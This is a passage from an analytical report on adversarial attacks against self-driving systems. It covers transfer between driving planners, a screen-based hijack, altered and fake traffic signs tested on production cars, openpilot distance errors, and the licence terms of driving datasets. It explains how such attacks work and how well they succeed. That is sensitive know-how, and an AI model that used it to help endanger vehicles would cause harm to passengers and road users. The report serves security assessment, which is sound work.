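Most of the attacks described so far make a model miss an object or put it in the wrong place. In an end-to-end system, the attacker can directly target the path the vehicle chooses. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four end-to-end planners: DiffusionDrive and three from the GTRS family. Each planner uses the camera images to score a fixed list of possible paths, then follows the one with the highest score. The attack changes the image so that a dangerous path gets the highest score.

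The researchers tested the planners on NAVSIM, a public benchmark that uses recorded drives. It scores each chosen path from 0 to 1, and gives zero if the car would cause a collision or leave the road. The attack used the planners' weights and changed no pixel in the front camera's image by more than 8 of 255 levels. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1% to 38%, and the GTRS planners' rates from 8–11% to 26–51%.

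To test transfer, the researchers computed one pattern for each planner, added it to every frame, and tried it unchanged on the other three planners. They report "near-zero transferability" between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family but give no figures. Some of the effect carried over between planners within the GTRS family.

| Designed on | Tested on | Score without attack | Score with transferred pattern | Score with a pattern designed on the target | Collision rate, before and after transfer |
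|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Dense | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 6.3%, 10.1% |
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 11.4%, 15.2% |
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-DP | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 5.1%, 11.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-Aug | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 11.4%, 15.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 6.3%, 7.6% |

Even between closely related models, the transferred patterns were much weaker than patterns designed on the target model. The strongest, transferred from GTRS-DP to GTRS-Dense, caused about 30% of the possible drop in score. Every collision rate in the table is a multiple of 1/79, which suggests that the test used 79 scenes. If so, each transferred pattern added only one to five collisions.

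The size of the drop in a planner's score is a far better guide to these transfers than the paper's attack success rate, which counts any drop as a success. The paper lists a success rate of 100% for several of them, but a patch of random colours also achieved 100% against GTRS-Aug on one drive, even though the score stayed at 0.82 and the collision rate did not change.

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the partial transfer to what the three GTRS planners share. All three use the same backbone (the part of a network that turns an image into features), crop and resize the camera images in the same way, and use the same module to convert the features into a view from above. DiffusionDrive has a different backbone and uses images of half the width and height, so shrinking the image may erase or distort a faint pattern computed for a GTRS planner.

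This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, since the planners also differ in how they generate and score paths. Another test in the same paper gives it mixed support. Smoothing the images before they reached DiffusionDrive raised its score under attack from 0.39 to 0.62, so the pattern designed on it depended on fine detail. Smoothing barely raised GTRS-DP's score, from 0.20 to 0.21. Patterns designed on GTRS-DP evidently still work after losing some detail, so something besides image size probably stopped them from working on DiffusionDrive.

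The result also weakens the idea that shared training data is enough for an attack to transfer. All these planners were trained for the same benchmark, so an attacker with any one of them had a surrogate trained on very similar recordings, but this did not help attacks transfer between families of planners. However, the transfer test used faint changes to the whole image. The researchers also simulated patches on other vehicles, which are closer to what an attacker could use on a road, but they did not test whether those transfer.

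*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in a journal in 2024, found weak transfer between two models that are more alike. The researchers looked for one faint pattern that would disturb both steering and speed throughout a driving video. Their main targets, CILRS and CILR, both use a ResNet to read the camera image. In simulated videos, patterns designed on CILRS changed that model's steering by an average of 29.2° and its speed by 22.3 km/h. Patterns designed on CILR changed its steering by an average of 25.6° and its speed by 19.6 km/h.

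The researchers then applied the patterns from CILRS to CILR. *UniAda* usually did better than two competing methods, but Zhang and colleagues describe the transfer of all three as weak. They show the results only in a graph. Their patterns changed pixels by no more than 2 of 255 levels, and in earlier experiments on image classifiers, such small changes rarely transferred. An attack limited to invisible changes may therefore fail to transfer even between models with related designs.

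Unlike these studies, *Challenger* (2025) deals with the transfer of dangerous manoeuvres between planners. It generates realistic videos, based on nuScenes scenes, in which another car cuts in or drives too close. Manoeuvres that caused trouble for one planner often caused trouble for others. The videos are useful for safety testing, but this result doesn't show that the planners share a hidden weakness, because a car that suddenly pulls into the lane is hard for any driver, human or machine, to handle.

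### A screen on the car in front

The most ambitious recent attack, described in *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), is meant to control a vehicle for an entire trip. The attacker's car, which has a screen on its rear, drives ahead of the target. The screen shows one of several patches, each designed beforehand to make the target steer in a certain direction. A camera on the attacker's car records how the target responds, and software switches patches if the target drifts from the attacker's chosen route.

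The researchers tested two driving models in the CARLA simulator. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which uses camera images and a language model to produce a driving path. TCP is a smaller, more conventional network. An attack counted as successful if the target came within about six metres of the attacker's chosen destination in the time allowed.

| Intersections on the route | SimLingo | TCP |
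|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

These rates are high for such different models. Sun and colleagues say the rates demonstrate strong transferability, but equal success against two models is evidence of transfer only if the attacker designed the patches on one and used them on the other. Sun and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. The first has the weights of the target, or of a similar model, but can't see the target's live output or planned route. The second has no access to the model and depends on transfer. The first could prepare a separate set of patches for each model.

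The paper's specific question about transfer is whether attacks work across models with different weights or different action heads, the final layers that produce the path. Such models can still share most of their design, so success between them would be less informative about a carmaker's unrelated network than the test between DiffusionDrive and GTRS.

Feedback from the camera may matter more than how well the patches transfer. When the attacker switched patches, SimLingo's steering moved in the intended direction only 73% of the time, yet 87% of the hijacks succeeded. If one patch failed, the software could try another. The attacker queries the target by watching it drive. This yields far less information than BadPart gets from a model's output, but it requires no access to the car's computer. Patches that transfer only moderately well might therefore be enough, provided the target keeps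 following and the attacker has time to correct mistakes.

In one simulated test, the attack failed in three of the 14 weather and lighting conditions, twice because heavy rain blurred the patch and once because low sunlight changed its colours. The researchers also tried the attack indoors with small model cars controlled by TCP. Neither the simulation nor the indoor test reproduces a production system, which may have other cameras, lidar, maps and checks on whether the car is still on its intended route.

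### Shared components and shared data

A carmaker and an attacker may also start from the same pretrained network, and some developers now build on complete vision-language models. SimLingo, for example, starts from InternVL2-1B, a public model that can describe images and answer questions about them. An attacker can download the same components whether or not the driving data is public.

Shared starting weights may partly explain the finding on architecture by Alecci and colleagues. They fine-tuned existing networks, following the standard PyTorch instructions, rather than training each from scratch. Two of their ResNets therefore probably started with identical weights, while a ResNet and a VGG did not. Their tests can't separate the effect of a common design from the effect of a common starting point. Mamede and colleagues did separate the two in their deepfake experiment, and found that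 each helped attacks transfer, by amounts that depended on the attack.

Modest evidence suggests that shared components help attacks transfer between driving models. The GTRS planners had the same backbone and handled images in the same way, but their patterns still lost most of their effect when transferred. The roof object also lost most of its advantage between two detectors of the same design. A common architecture seems necessary for much of the transfer seen in these studies, but it does not make up for different training data and sensors.

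Attacking a public backbone alone might not achieve much either. In one comparison, Bouzidi and colleagues changed the image to make the backbone's features differ as much as possible from normal, ignoring the path the planner chose. This had no harmful effect on DiffusionDrive. It lowered the GTRS planners' scores by 19% to 23%, whereas attacks on the complete planners lowered them by 40% to 80%. The backbone attacks also relied on full access to the backbones after they had been trained for driving. An attacker with only the original public version would have a less accurate copy to work from.

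The weights of a complete driving model are more useful to an attacker than a dataset. If a carmaker took a published planner and trained it further on its own recordings, the published version would share the product's architecture, image processing and starting weights, so it would resemble the product more closely than any surrogate an outsider trained on KITTI. If the product runs the published model itself, the attack doesn't need to transfer. This is already the case for openpilot, whose model anyone can download.

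Companies seldom disclose which public components they use, so it is hard to know how often this applies to robotaxis and carmakers' own systems. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker could infer a lot from a car's make and model. That seems optimistic when the company designs its own network and trains it on recordings from its own fleet. Neither public weights nor public data would closely match such a system, and the attacker would be in roughly the position of someone using DiffusionDrive to attack GTRS.

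On this evidence, open weights probably help an attacker more than open data when the target is derived from the published model, and neither helps very much when it isn't. But academic groups were able to train and publish planners such as DiffusionDrive because public recordings were available, so an attacker who downloads such a planner benefits from the data without using them directly.

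## What happened when transferred attacks were tried on production cars

Outsiders can rent a production car and drive it past an altered sign, even though they can't measure how closely a surrogate resembles the carmaker's private model. A few research groups have done this, and almost all of them tested traffic-sign recognition, a driver-assistance function that reads signs with a camera behind the windscreen and shows them on the dashboard. Researchers can see on the dashboard whether an attack has worked, so they don't need access to the car's software. Attacks that hide a real sign have mostly failed in these tests, but a recent attack that creates a false sign nearly always worked.

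### Speed signs on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues describe what they believe was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. They worked in the automotive security unit of Harman, a car electronics supplier, and wanted to make a car misread speed limits, for example by reading a 50 km/h sign as 100 km/h.

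The researchers trained two surrogate classifiers on 11,400 pictures of speed signs from GTSRB, a public collection of German traffic-sign images. They used Expectation over Transformation to keep the alterations to the signs effective as angle and light changed. Even so, they at first expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive.

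The researchers therefore screened the designs before printing any. They displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from various angles and distances, and ran the photographs through another classifier with a different architecture. Each sign's score was the share of views in which the alteration fooled this classifier, counting only views in which it had classified the unaltered sign correctly. About 100 signs scored above 90%. The researchers then chose by hand which of these to print, based on the score and how noticeable the alteration was.

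The researchers placed the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert, drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, and recorded the output of the car's sign-recognition system. Around 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

The 40% figure covers only signs that had already fooled one unfamiliar classifier from nearly every angle, not all attacks designed on public sign images. If 40% of the 100 finalists would have fooled the car and none of the rejected signs would have, the success rate for the original 1,500 would be only 2.7%. The true rate could be higher, because some of the rejected signs might have worked, or lower, because the researchers picked the most promising finalists to test. But an attacker could screen signs in the same way, so 40% is the more relevant figure for someone with time to do so, at least against this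 car.

The figure also depends on how the researchers counted. Sometimes the sign-recognition system froze for about a minute. The researchers had not designed the signs to do this, but they counted it as a success because it disrupted the system. When the car displayed no sign at all, they counted a failure, reasoning that ignoring an altered sign is an acceptable response. In a study of hiding attacks, the same result would count as a success.

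### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars, which they call C1 to C4. The five possible models are the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They do not reveal which four they tested, under an agreement with the manufacturers.

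Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that hide a sign by changing its surface: RP2, SIB and FTE, published in 2018, 2019 and 2022. Earlier papers had reported that all three transferred between research models when printed, and FTE had also fooled one unidentified car. None of the attack code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks after consulting the original researchers. On the original surrogate models, their versions of RP2 and FTE worked about as well as the published ones, and their SIB worked better.

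The researchers designed each attack using two common detectors with different architectures, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates. For STOP signs, they downloaded versions already trained on COCO, a general collection of web images. For 25 mph speed-limit signs, they trained both detectors on ARTS, a public collection of US traffic-sign images.

C1 recognises STOP signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both. Combining these five pairings of car and sign with each attack and surrogate gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each one three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in sunny weather. An attack failed if the car correctly displayed the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a STOP sign or while passing a speed-limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

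The table shows how many combinations succeeded.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | STOP sign, C1 | STOP sign, C2 | Speed limit, C2 to C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both involved STOP signs in C2 and worked in all three runs. One was RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was SIB designed on YOLO v5.

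The two averages measure slightly different things. Studies of this kind usually report the share of video frames in which an attack fools a research detector, whereas Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car never displayed the sign during the whole approach. The earlier results also predicted poorly which attack would work. FTE had by far the highest transfer rate but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest and succeeded once.

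Thirty combinations are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 22%, and they aren't, because they involve only four cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts sales from all five candidate brands when the team tested only four, and it assumes that every model from a brand uses the same system.

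The average is also of little use to an attacker targeting a particular car. An attacker who tried all six versions would find two that reliably hid STOP signs from C2, but none that worked reliably on any of the other three cars.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues investigated why attacks that worked on research models failed on cars. They parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 responded every time as if the sign were still there. Unlike C1, these three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it.

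With such a memory, an attacker trying to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. An attacker trying to create a false sign has to succeed only once. If there are m such moments, and the attack works at moment i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then:

chance of hiding a sign = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₘ)

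The table works this out for an illustrative case with ten moments.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a sign | Creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | more than 99.99% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | practically 0% | 65% |

An attack that hides a sign 90% of the time therefore usually fails against such a car, while one that creates a false sign only 10% of the time usually works.

The average over all frames can greatly overstate an attack's success when the attack is weak at one distance. Given full access to the detector, FTE hid a STOP sign in 89% of frames taken within 5 m but in only 3% of those taken from 15 to 20 m. Its average was 47.5%, but Wang and colleagues estimate that it would succeed only 5.2% of the time once memory is taken into account. When they transferred the three hiding attacks to six research detectors, the attacks worked in 39% of frames on average,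 and the same adjustment lowered this to 13%.

SIB also has a version that creates false signs. With full access to the detector, it fooled the model in about a third as many frames as the hiding version did. But after adjusting for memory, its estimated success rate was 88%, compared with 45% for hiding. For transferred attacks, the estimates were 64% for false signs and 12% for hiding.

The number of moments depends on how fast the car is moving:

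m = d / (v · t)

Here d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the shortest time it needs to store a detection. Suppose d is 30 m, t is one second, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second. At 30 mph the car covers the 30 m in about 2.2 seconds, and the attack succeeds 79% of the time. At 5 mph it takes 13.4 seconds, and the attack succeeds 24% of the time. By this formula, testing at 5 mph made the signs harder to hide than they would be at normal speeds.

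### Does memory explain the failures?

The differences between the cars do not fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. If memory were the main obstacle, C1, the only car without it, should have been the easiest to fool, but it displayed the STOP sign in all 18 attack runs. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, has the memory.

This comparison has its own weaknesses. Only one car, C1, lacked the memory, and its detector may have been harder to fool. The scoring may also have had much the same effect as memory, because an attack counted as a failure if C1 displayed the STOP sign even briefly before passing it. An attack on C1 may therefore have needed to work at nearly every moment, just as an attack on the cars with memory did.

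Memory could still explain the failures on C3 and C4. But every car that recognised speed-limit signs also remembered them, so these tests can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of sign type. C2 remembered both types but resisted all six attacks on speed-limit signs and only four of the six on STOP signs, so something other than memory must account for that difference. The surrogates for the two signs were trained on different datasets, and C2 may use a different detection threshold for each sign.

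The results also suggest that successive moments are far from independent. Every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 m, so an attack that had to work every second, with an independent 90% chance each time, would succeed in all three runs only about 1% of the time. Two attacks succeeded in all three runs on C2. They probably exploited a weakness that was present throughout the approach. If so, the ten-moment example exaggerates how much memory protects a car.

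A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the attacks did not transfer. The carmakers' models probably differ from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN in architecture and training data, and laboratory attacks often transferred poorly between models that differed in these ways. Memory would then matter mainly for attacks that transfer in part, working at some distances but not others. Wang and colleagues also rule out the possibility that the cars got the signs from maps, because they had put the signs up temporarily on a roof.

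### An attack that creates false signs

On production cars, the evidence so far suggests that creating a fake sign is easier than hiding a real one, the opposite of what laboratory results on image classifiers suggested. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an AI image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. They describe the method, DiffSign, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*.

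Their surrogate was again YOLO v5. For STOP signs, they used the standard version trained on COCO, and for speed limits, they retrained it on TT100K, a public collection of traffic-sign images. They then tested two production cars from leading brands, driving past each poster ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon. Between runs, they moved the car away from the site to clear its memory. A false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a warning about children crossing.

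This is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, and memory should produce a difference in that direction. But the two studies used different methods and may have used different cars, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to memory. DiffSign also transferred much better than SIB between research detectors, which do not have this memory. In a computer simulation, SIB's false STOP sign fooled its surrogate in 99% of cases but the seven other detectors in only 0.5% to 20%. DiffSign's fooled the seven detectors other than its surrogate in 42% to 100%. The three attacks that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2018 to 2022, so the low success rate may not apply to newer methods.

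DiffSign's posters may transfer well because they still resemble signs. Ma and colleagues removed features that people rely on, such as the word "STOP", but often kept the shape and colours. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought an image made this way contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. If one detector accepts a red octagon without the word, others probably will too, whatever data they were trained on. This is only a plausible explanation, and Ma and colleagues say the reasons for the strong transfer remain poorly understood.

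The researchers also tested only two cars and two types of sign. In their camera tests, the false STOP sign succeeded at night in 48% of frames. They argue that memory could raise that rate to 100% for a whole system, but they did not test this on a car.

### The public data behind the sign tests

None of the above attacks on production cars used a multi-sensor driving dataset. The surrogates were trained on GTSRB, COCO, ARTS or TT100K, which provide camera images without synchronised lidar or radar. For STOP signs, the researchers did not train a surrogate because they could download trained detectors.

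The sign tests are only indirect evidence about the risk of releasing datasets such as nuScenes or Waymo's. They show that someone can design a working attack on a production car with public images and an ordinary detector. All these tests would have been possible even if companies had never released their lidar and radar recordings. The failed attacks don't show that multi-sensor data are harmless, since none of the researchers tried to fool a system that combines sensors.

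The hiding attacks might have been more successful if they had been designed on camera images from a driving dataset instead of COCO. Driving datasets show signs from moving cars, so their images are closer to a carmaker's recordings than COCO's web images are. Researchers could test this by designing the same attack once on each type of dataset and trying both versions on the same cars.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong manoeuvre

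The sign tests recorded what the car reported, not how it drove. In many cars, sign recognition only informs the driver, who can see the real sign. Some systems, including Tesla's, also respond to signs automatically, as Wang and colleagues note, but none of these three studies reports a production car braking or speeding up because of an altered sign.

When software does control the vehicle, it has several ways to keep a detection error from affecting driving. If a tracker keeps a lost object for two seconds at 20 frames a second, an attack must hide the object for 40 frames in a row to make the tracker drop it. An attack that works in 90% of frames, independently, has only a 1.5% chance of succeeding in every frame of a given 40-frame stretch. Many trackers also require several detections before they accept a new object, so a brief false detection is less likely to matter.

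Combining sensors protects better against some errors than others. A lidar can detect a car whatever is printed on its rear, but it can't easily check what is on a sign, though a map that includes signs could. For 12 of the 13 leading brands that offer sign recognition, however, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the function uses anything except a camera.

Whether a detection error changes the car's path depends on the planning software. A missed STOP sign has no effect if the car is already stopping behind another vehicle, and a false sign may be detected too late to matter. Ma and colleagues tested the second case in a simulator, with ten runs for each attack. Their false STOP sign made the car stop every time, while the older attacks never did. In an outdoor camera test, the older SIB pattern fooled the detector only within about 15 m, while DiffSign's pattern worked from up to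 30 m. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not affect a complete driving system.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses simple repeating patterns to disturb stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images. In a real-world test, just half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The attack did not require adversarial machine learning, so it needed neither a surrogate model nor training data.

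### openpilot

The open driver-assistance system openpilot works with more than 300 car models. Its driving model is public, so attackers can design attacks directly against it instead of transferring them from another model.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far attacks could shift the model's estimate of the distance to the car ahead. It used recorded videos from comma2k19, a public driving dataset, and changed only the part of each frame that showed that car. The table gives the average error in metres.

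| Change to the image | Car within 20 m | Car 20 to 40 m away | Car 60 to 80 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One-step gradient attack | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Auto-PGD, a stronger attack with many steps | 34.5 | 8.4 | 8.5 |

The errors were largest at close range, where the car ahead fills more of the image and a mistake is most dangerous. The researchers edited video files and did not drive a car, so the results show how vulnerable the model is but don't show whether a printed patch would work.

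They also found that a defence can be dangerous. Randomly changing the images, for example by resizing and padding them, reduced the average error Auto-PGD caused for cars within 20 m from 34.5 m to 5.0 m. But for cars 60 to 80 m away, it shifted the estimates by 21 m in the opposite direction. The shift was 24 m when the images contained only random noise, so the defence itself was probably the cause.

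*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined how such errors would affect a moving car. The researchers connected openpilot's control software to a driving simulator and inserted errors directly into the driving model's output. Some runs had errors of 10 to 38 m in the distance to the car ahead, some had small steering errors, and some had both. The researchers based the error sizes on earlier studies of adversarial patches.

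With no safeguard active, all 360 simulated drives under attack ended in an accident, counting lane departures as accidents. Without any attack, openpilot had accidents in 12 of 120 drives, mostly when the car ahead braked suddenly. The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

| Safeguard | Distance errors | Steering errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
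| Emergency braking that relies on the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |

Using a separate sensor raised the share of distance-error accidents prevented from about a fifth to 100%. It helped much less with steering errors, because braking does not return a car to its lane. Adding safeguards could also reduce the share of accidents prevented. With both kinds of error, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but a driver with emergency braking and a check on unsafe commands prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency braking overriding the driver.

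Chen and colleagues measured the 100% accident rate starting from errors that successful patches had caused. They point out that only some patches fool the model and lead to unsafe driving, so the rate is not the chance that a patch on the road causes a crash. They also simulated the driver with fixed rules. Their experiment is more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting how often attacks would succeed.

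### Robotaxis with lidar

No one appears to have published a test of a transferred attack on a lidar-equipped robotaxi in commercial service. Such a test would be the most relevant to multi-sensor datasets, because the attacker might have to fool the camera and lidar together.

The closest evidence comes from research vehicles and separate components. UC Irvine describes a test on a car with lidar and a camera. Neither perception model identified a 3D-printed object shaped like a rock. A second sensor therefore does not guarantee safety if one object can fool both. Possible defences reduced the attack's success rate only to 66%. The test did not use a robotaxi company's own system, which may have different models and more sensors.

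Other researchers have tested lidar sensors without a complete vehicle. Bell reports that Takami Sato and colleagues tried to inject false signals into nine commercial lidars and found weaknesses in both older and newer models. Waymo's robotaxis use lidar, but the study did not test them. Signal injection also may not require a surrogate model.

Even on recorded data, there is little evidence about how attacks affect current lidar models. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) note in *ATLAS* that earlier studies concentrated on attack equipment, defences and early detectors. Their benchmark adds false points to real driving sequences, or removes real points, to test how well newer models perform.

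The lack of published robotaxi tests is not evidence that robotaxis are safe from these attacks. Wang and colleagues could rent ordinary cars and drive them on an empty roof, but a robotaxi normally stays under its operator's control. Testing one on public streets without permission could endanger passengers and other road users. Outside researchers would probably need the company to lend them a vehicle and share what its perception model detected. Robotaxi companies may have run such tests but do not seem to have published the results.

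## The terms on which driving data are released

Publishers attach conditions to driving datasets mainly to protect their business and the people in the recordings. None of the licences compared below mentions adversarial attacks or security research. Most leave researchers free to study attacks. NVIDIA's probably doesn't, although it allows carmakers to use the data commercially.

### Five licences

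KITTI and Argoverse use a standard Creative Commons licence. So does nuScenes, according to *The nuScenes dataset for autonomous driving*, a guide from the labelling company Segments.ai. This licence lets people copy, alter and pass on the data for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and release any altered version under the same licence. Waymo (2025) and NVIDIA wrote their own licences.

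| Dataset | Registration | Commercial use | Redistribution | Trained models | Privacy | Security research or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (March 2025) | Google account, acceptance of terms | No | Only to other registered users | May be shared under the same terms | Blurred faces and plates; users must obey privacy law | No specific clause; website terms ban illegal use |
| nuScenes | Account, acceptance of terms | Only with a separate licence | Yes, under the same licence | Not mentioned | Blurred faces and plates; removal form | None in the Creative Commons licence |
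| Argoverse 2 | None; downloading counts as acceptance | No | Yes, under the same licence | Not mentioned | Blurred faces and plates; ban on identifying people | No specific clause; Argo AI could refuse uses that might harm its reputation |
| KITTI | None in the licence | No | Yes, under the same licence | Not mentioned | Removal on request | None |
| NVIDIA | Hugging Face account, acceptance of terms | Yes, to develop vehicles with NVIDIA technology | No | Not mentioned, but "output" is confidential | Anonymised recordings; ban on identifying people | No specific clause; bans every use except vehicle development |

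The Creative Commons licence was written for works such as texts and pictures, and it is legally unsettled whether a trained model counts as an altered version of its training data. If it does, anyone who publishes the model must release the weights under the same licence; otherwise, they can choose their own terms.

The line between free and commercial use is also sometimes unclear. Motional offers its datasets free for academic use and sells commercial licences. Fong and colleagues write that startups can also use Motional's nuScenes for free, but the Segments.ai guide describes free use as strictly non-commercial. Torc, in its *Commercial Use Policy* for TruckDrive, tells anyone who is unsure to ask before going ahead.

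Argo AI's 2021 terms came closest to a rule against embarrassing research. The company reserved the right to refuse or end a licence for any use that could damage its reputation, which might have included a widely reported attack. But the Creative Commons licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows it, so Argo AI probably could not have withdrawn it on this ground. The company has since closed, and the *Terms and Conditions* in Argoverse's newer user guide no longer include the clause.

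### Waymo's nine conditions

Waymo permits use of its data for "research, teaching, scientific publication and personal experimentation", so users don't need a university post. In one example from Waymo's *FAQ*, a researcher at a technology company may use the data to experiment on internal systems and submit the resulting algorithm to a conference. In another, an engineer at a self-driving company may not use it to train a temporary detector for a vehicle on a test track.

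Users agree to nine conditions:

1. They credit Waymo in anything they make with the data, including models.
2. They share the data only with registered users, apart from small extracts in papers. They may share trained models more widely, under the same terms.
3. They obey privacy law.
4. They don't use the data, or any model trained on it, to operate a vehicle, to run a product or service, or for other commercial purposes.
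5. They don't sue Waymo for infringing their rights in anything they developed with the data.
6. They accept Waymo's website terms.
7. They accept the data without a warranty and can't claim damages from Waymo.
8. They have only the rights the licence gives them, and must ask Waymo for a commercial licence.
9. If they break the terms, they lose their rights and must delete the data.

Training a detector on the data, designing an adversarial object against it and publishing the results all seem to count as research or scientific publication.

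The website terms that condition 6 brings in make little difference to this. Waymo (2018) wrote them for its websites and other online products, which it calls its "Services". Users may not reverse engineer any aspect of the Services or use them for an illegal or unauthorised purpose.

The website terms' ban on reverse engineering the "Services" probably doesn't cover training a surrogate model, though someone could argue otherwise. The definition of "Services" fits the download site much better than the software in a robotaxi. The attacker also trains a separate network, hoping it has similar weaknesses, rather than reconstructing Waymo's software. Where the website terms conflict with more specific ones, the specific ones apply, and the dataset licence expressly allows people to train models.

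The ban on illegal use would cover someone who used the data to design an object and then endangered traffic with it. Endangering traffic is already a crime in most places, so the ban adds little. Neither document contains a rule specifically about adversarial use.

Some of the conditions could hinder safety research more than they hinder attacks. Condition 4 bars any use in operating a vehicle, even for a non-commercial purpose. A university that trained a more robust detector on Waymo's data would apparently break the licence if the detector helped to drive a research car, even on a closed track. The university could still test the detector on recordings. Tests of whole driving systems are already uncommon, and this condition makes them harder to carry out.

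The website terms also require users to cover Waymo's losses from claims connected with their use of the Services. If someone copied a published attack and injured a passenger, Waymo might try to recover its costs from the researchers who designed the attack. It is unclear whether a court would allow this, but the possibility could worry a university's lawyers.

Condition 5 could improve safety. If researchers use the data to develop a defence and patent it, Waymo can adopt the defence without being sued by them.

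### Overlap with private training data

A ban on commercial use makes it less likely that other companies have trained their vehicles on the public recordings. This should make attacks harder to transfer, since in the early experiment with handwritten digits, attacks transferred more easily between models trained on the same images.

The ban doesn't protect Waymo in this way, because its public recordings are a sample of the data it uses to train its own system. An attacker who wanted to fool a Waymo robotaxi would probably do better with Waymo's dataset than with KITTI.

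Waymo chose the segments in its Motion Dataset for their interesting interactions, such as merges and unprotected turns, so they aren't a random sample of its driving. A surrogate model trained on the public data also matches the company's system less closely as Waymo changes its sensors and models. Nobody outside Waymo appears to have measured how well such a surrogate matches the current system.

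NVIDIA's licence could increase the overlap between public datasets and the data carmakers use for training. It lets companies use the recordings to develop vehicles for sale, provided they use NVIDIA technology, so a carmaker's model and an attacker's surrogate could be trained on the same recordings. It isn't publicly known which carmakers, if any, have trained their models on them. A company could reduce the overlap by adding its own recordings, which it would probably need anyway to suit its cameras.

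### How easily an attacker can get round the terms

Registering takes little effort. Waymo requires a Google account, which is free. The nuScenes instructions have users create an account and accept the terms before downloading nuImages, a companion collection of street photographs. However, Motional's *nuScenes* entry in Amazon's registry of open data gives a command for listing the nuScenes files without signing in. This doesn't prove that the files can be downloaded without an account, but it suggests that the account is not much of a barrier.

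Waymo's sharing rules also leave a way round registration. Only registered users may receive copies of the recordings, but anyone may receive a model trained on them, or a new dataset generated from such a model, as long as the sender includes the licence and the required notices. An attacker could therefore download a finished surrogate model, or perhaps a collection of synthetic scenes, without contacting Waymo. Not having to train a model would probably help the attacker more than avoiding registration.

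A licence does not stop someone who is willing to break it. Waymo can end a violator's rights and demand that they delete the data, but it first has to identify them, and a printed patch is unlikely to reveal which dataset its designer used. Losing the licence would also hardly matter to someone prepared to cause a crash, since they would already be risking criminal charges.

NVIDIA tries to keep more control over copies. Its licence expires 12 months after the download, and users must then destroy the data. They must also keep track of where they store it and, if asked, certify in writing that they have deleted it. These duties may work well with a carmaker that has a legal department, but they offer little protection against an anonymous user.

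### NVIDIA's restrictions on research

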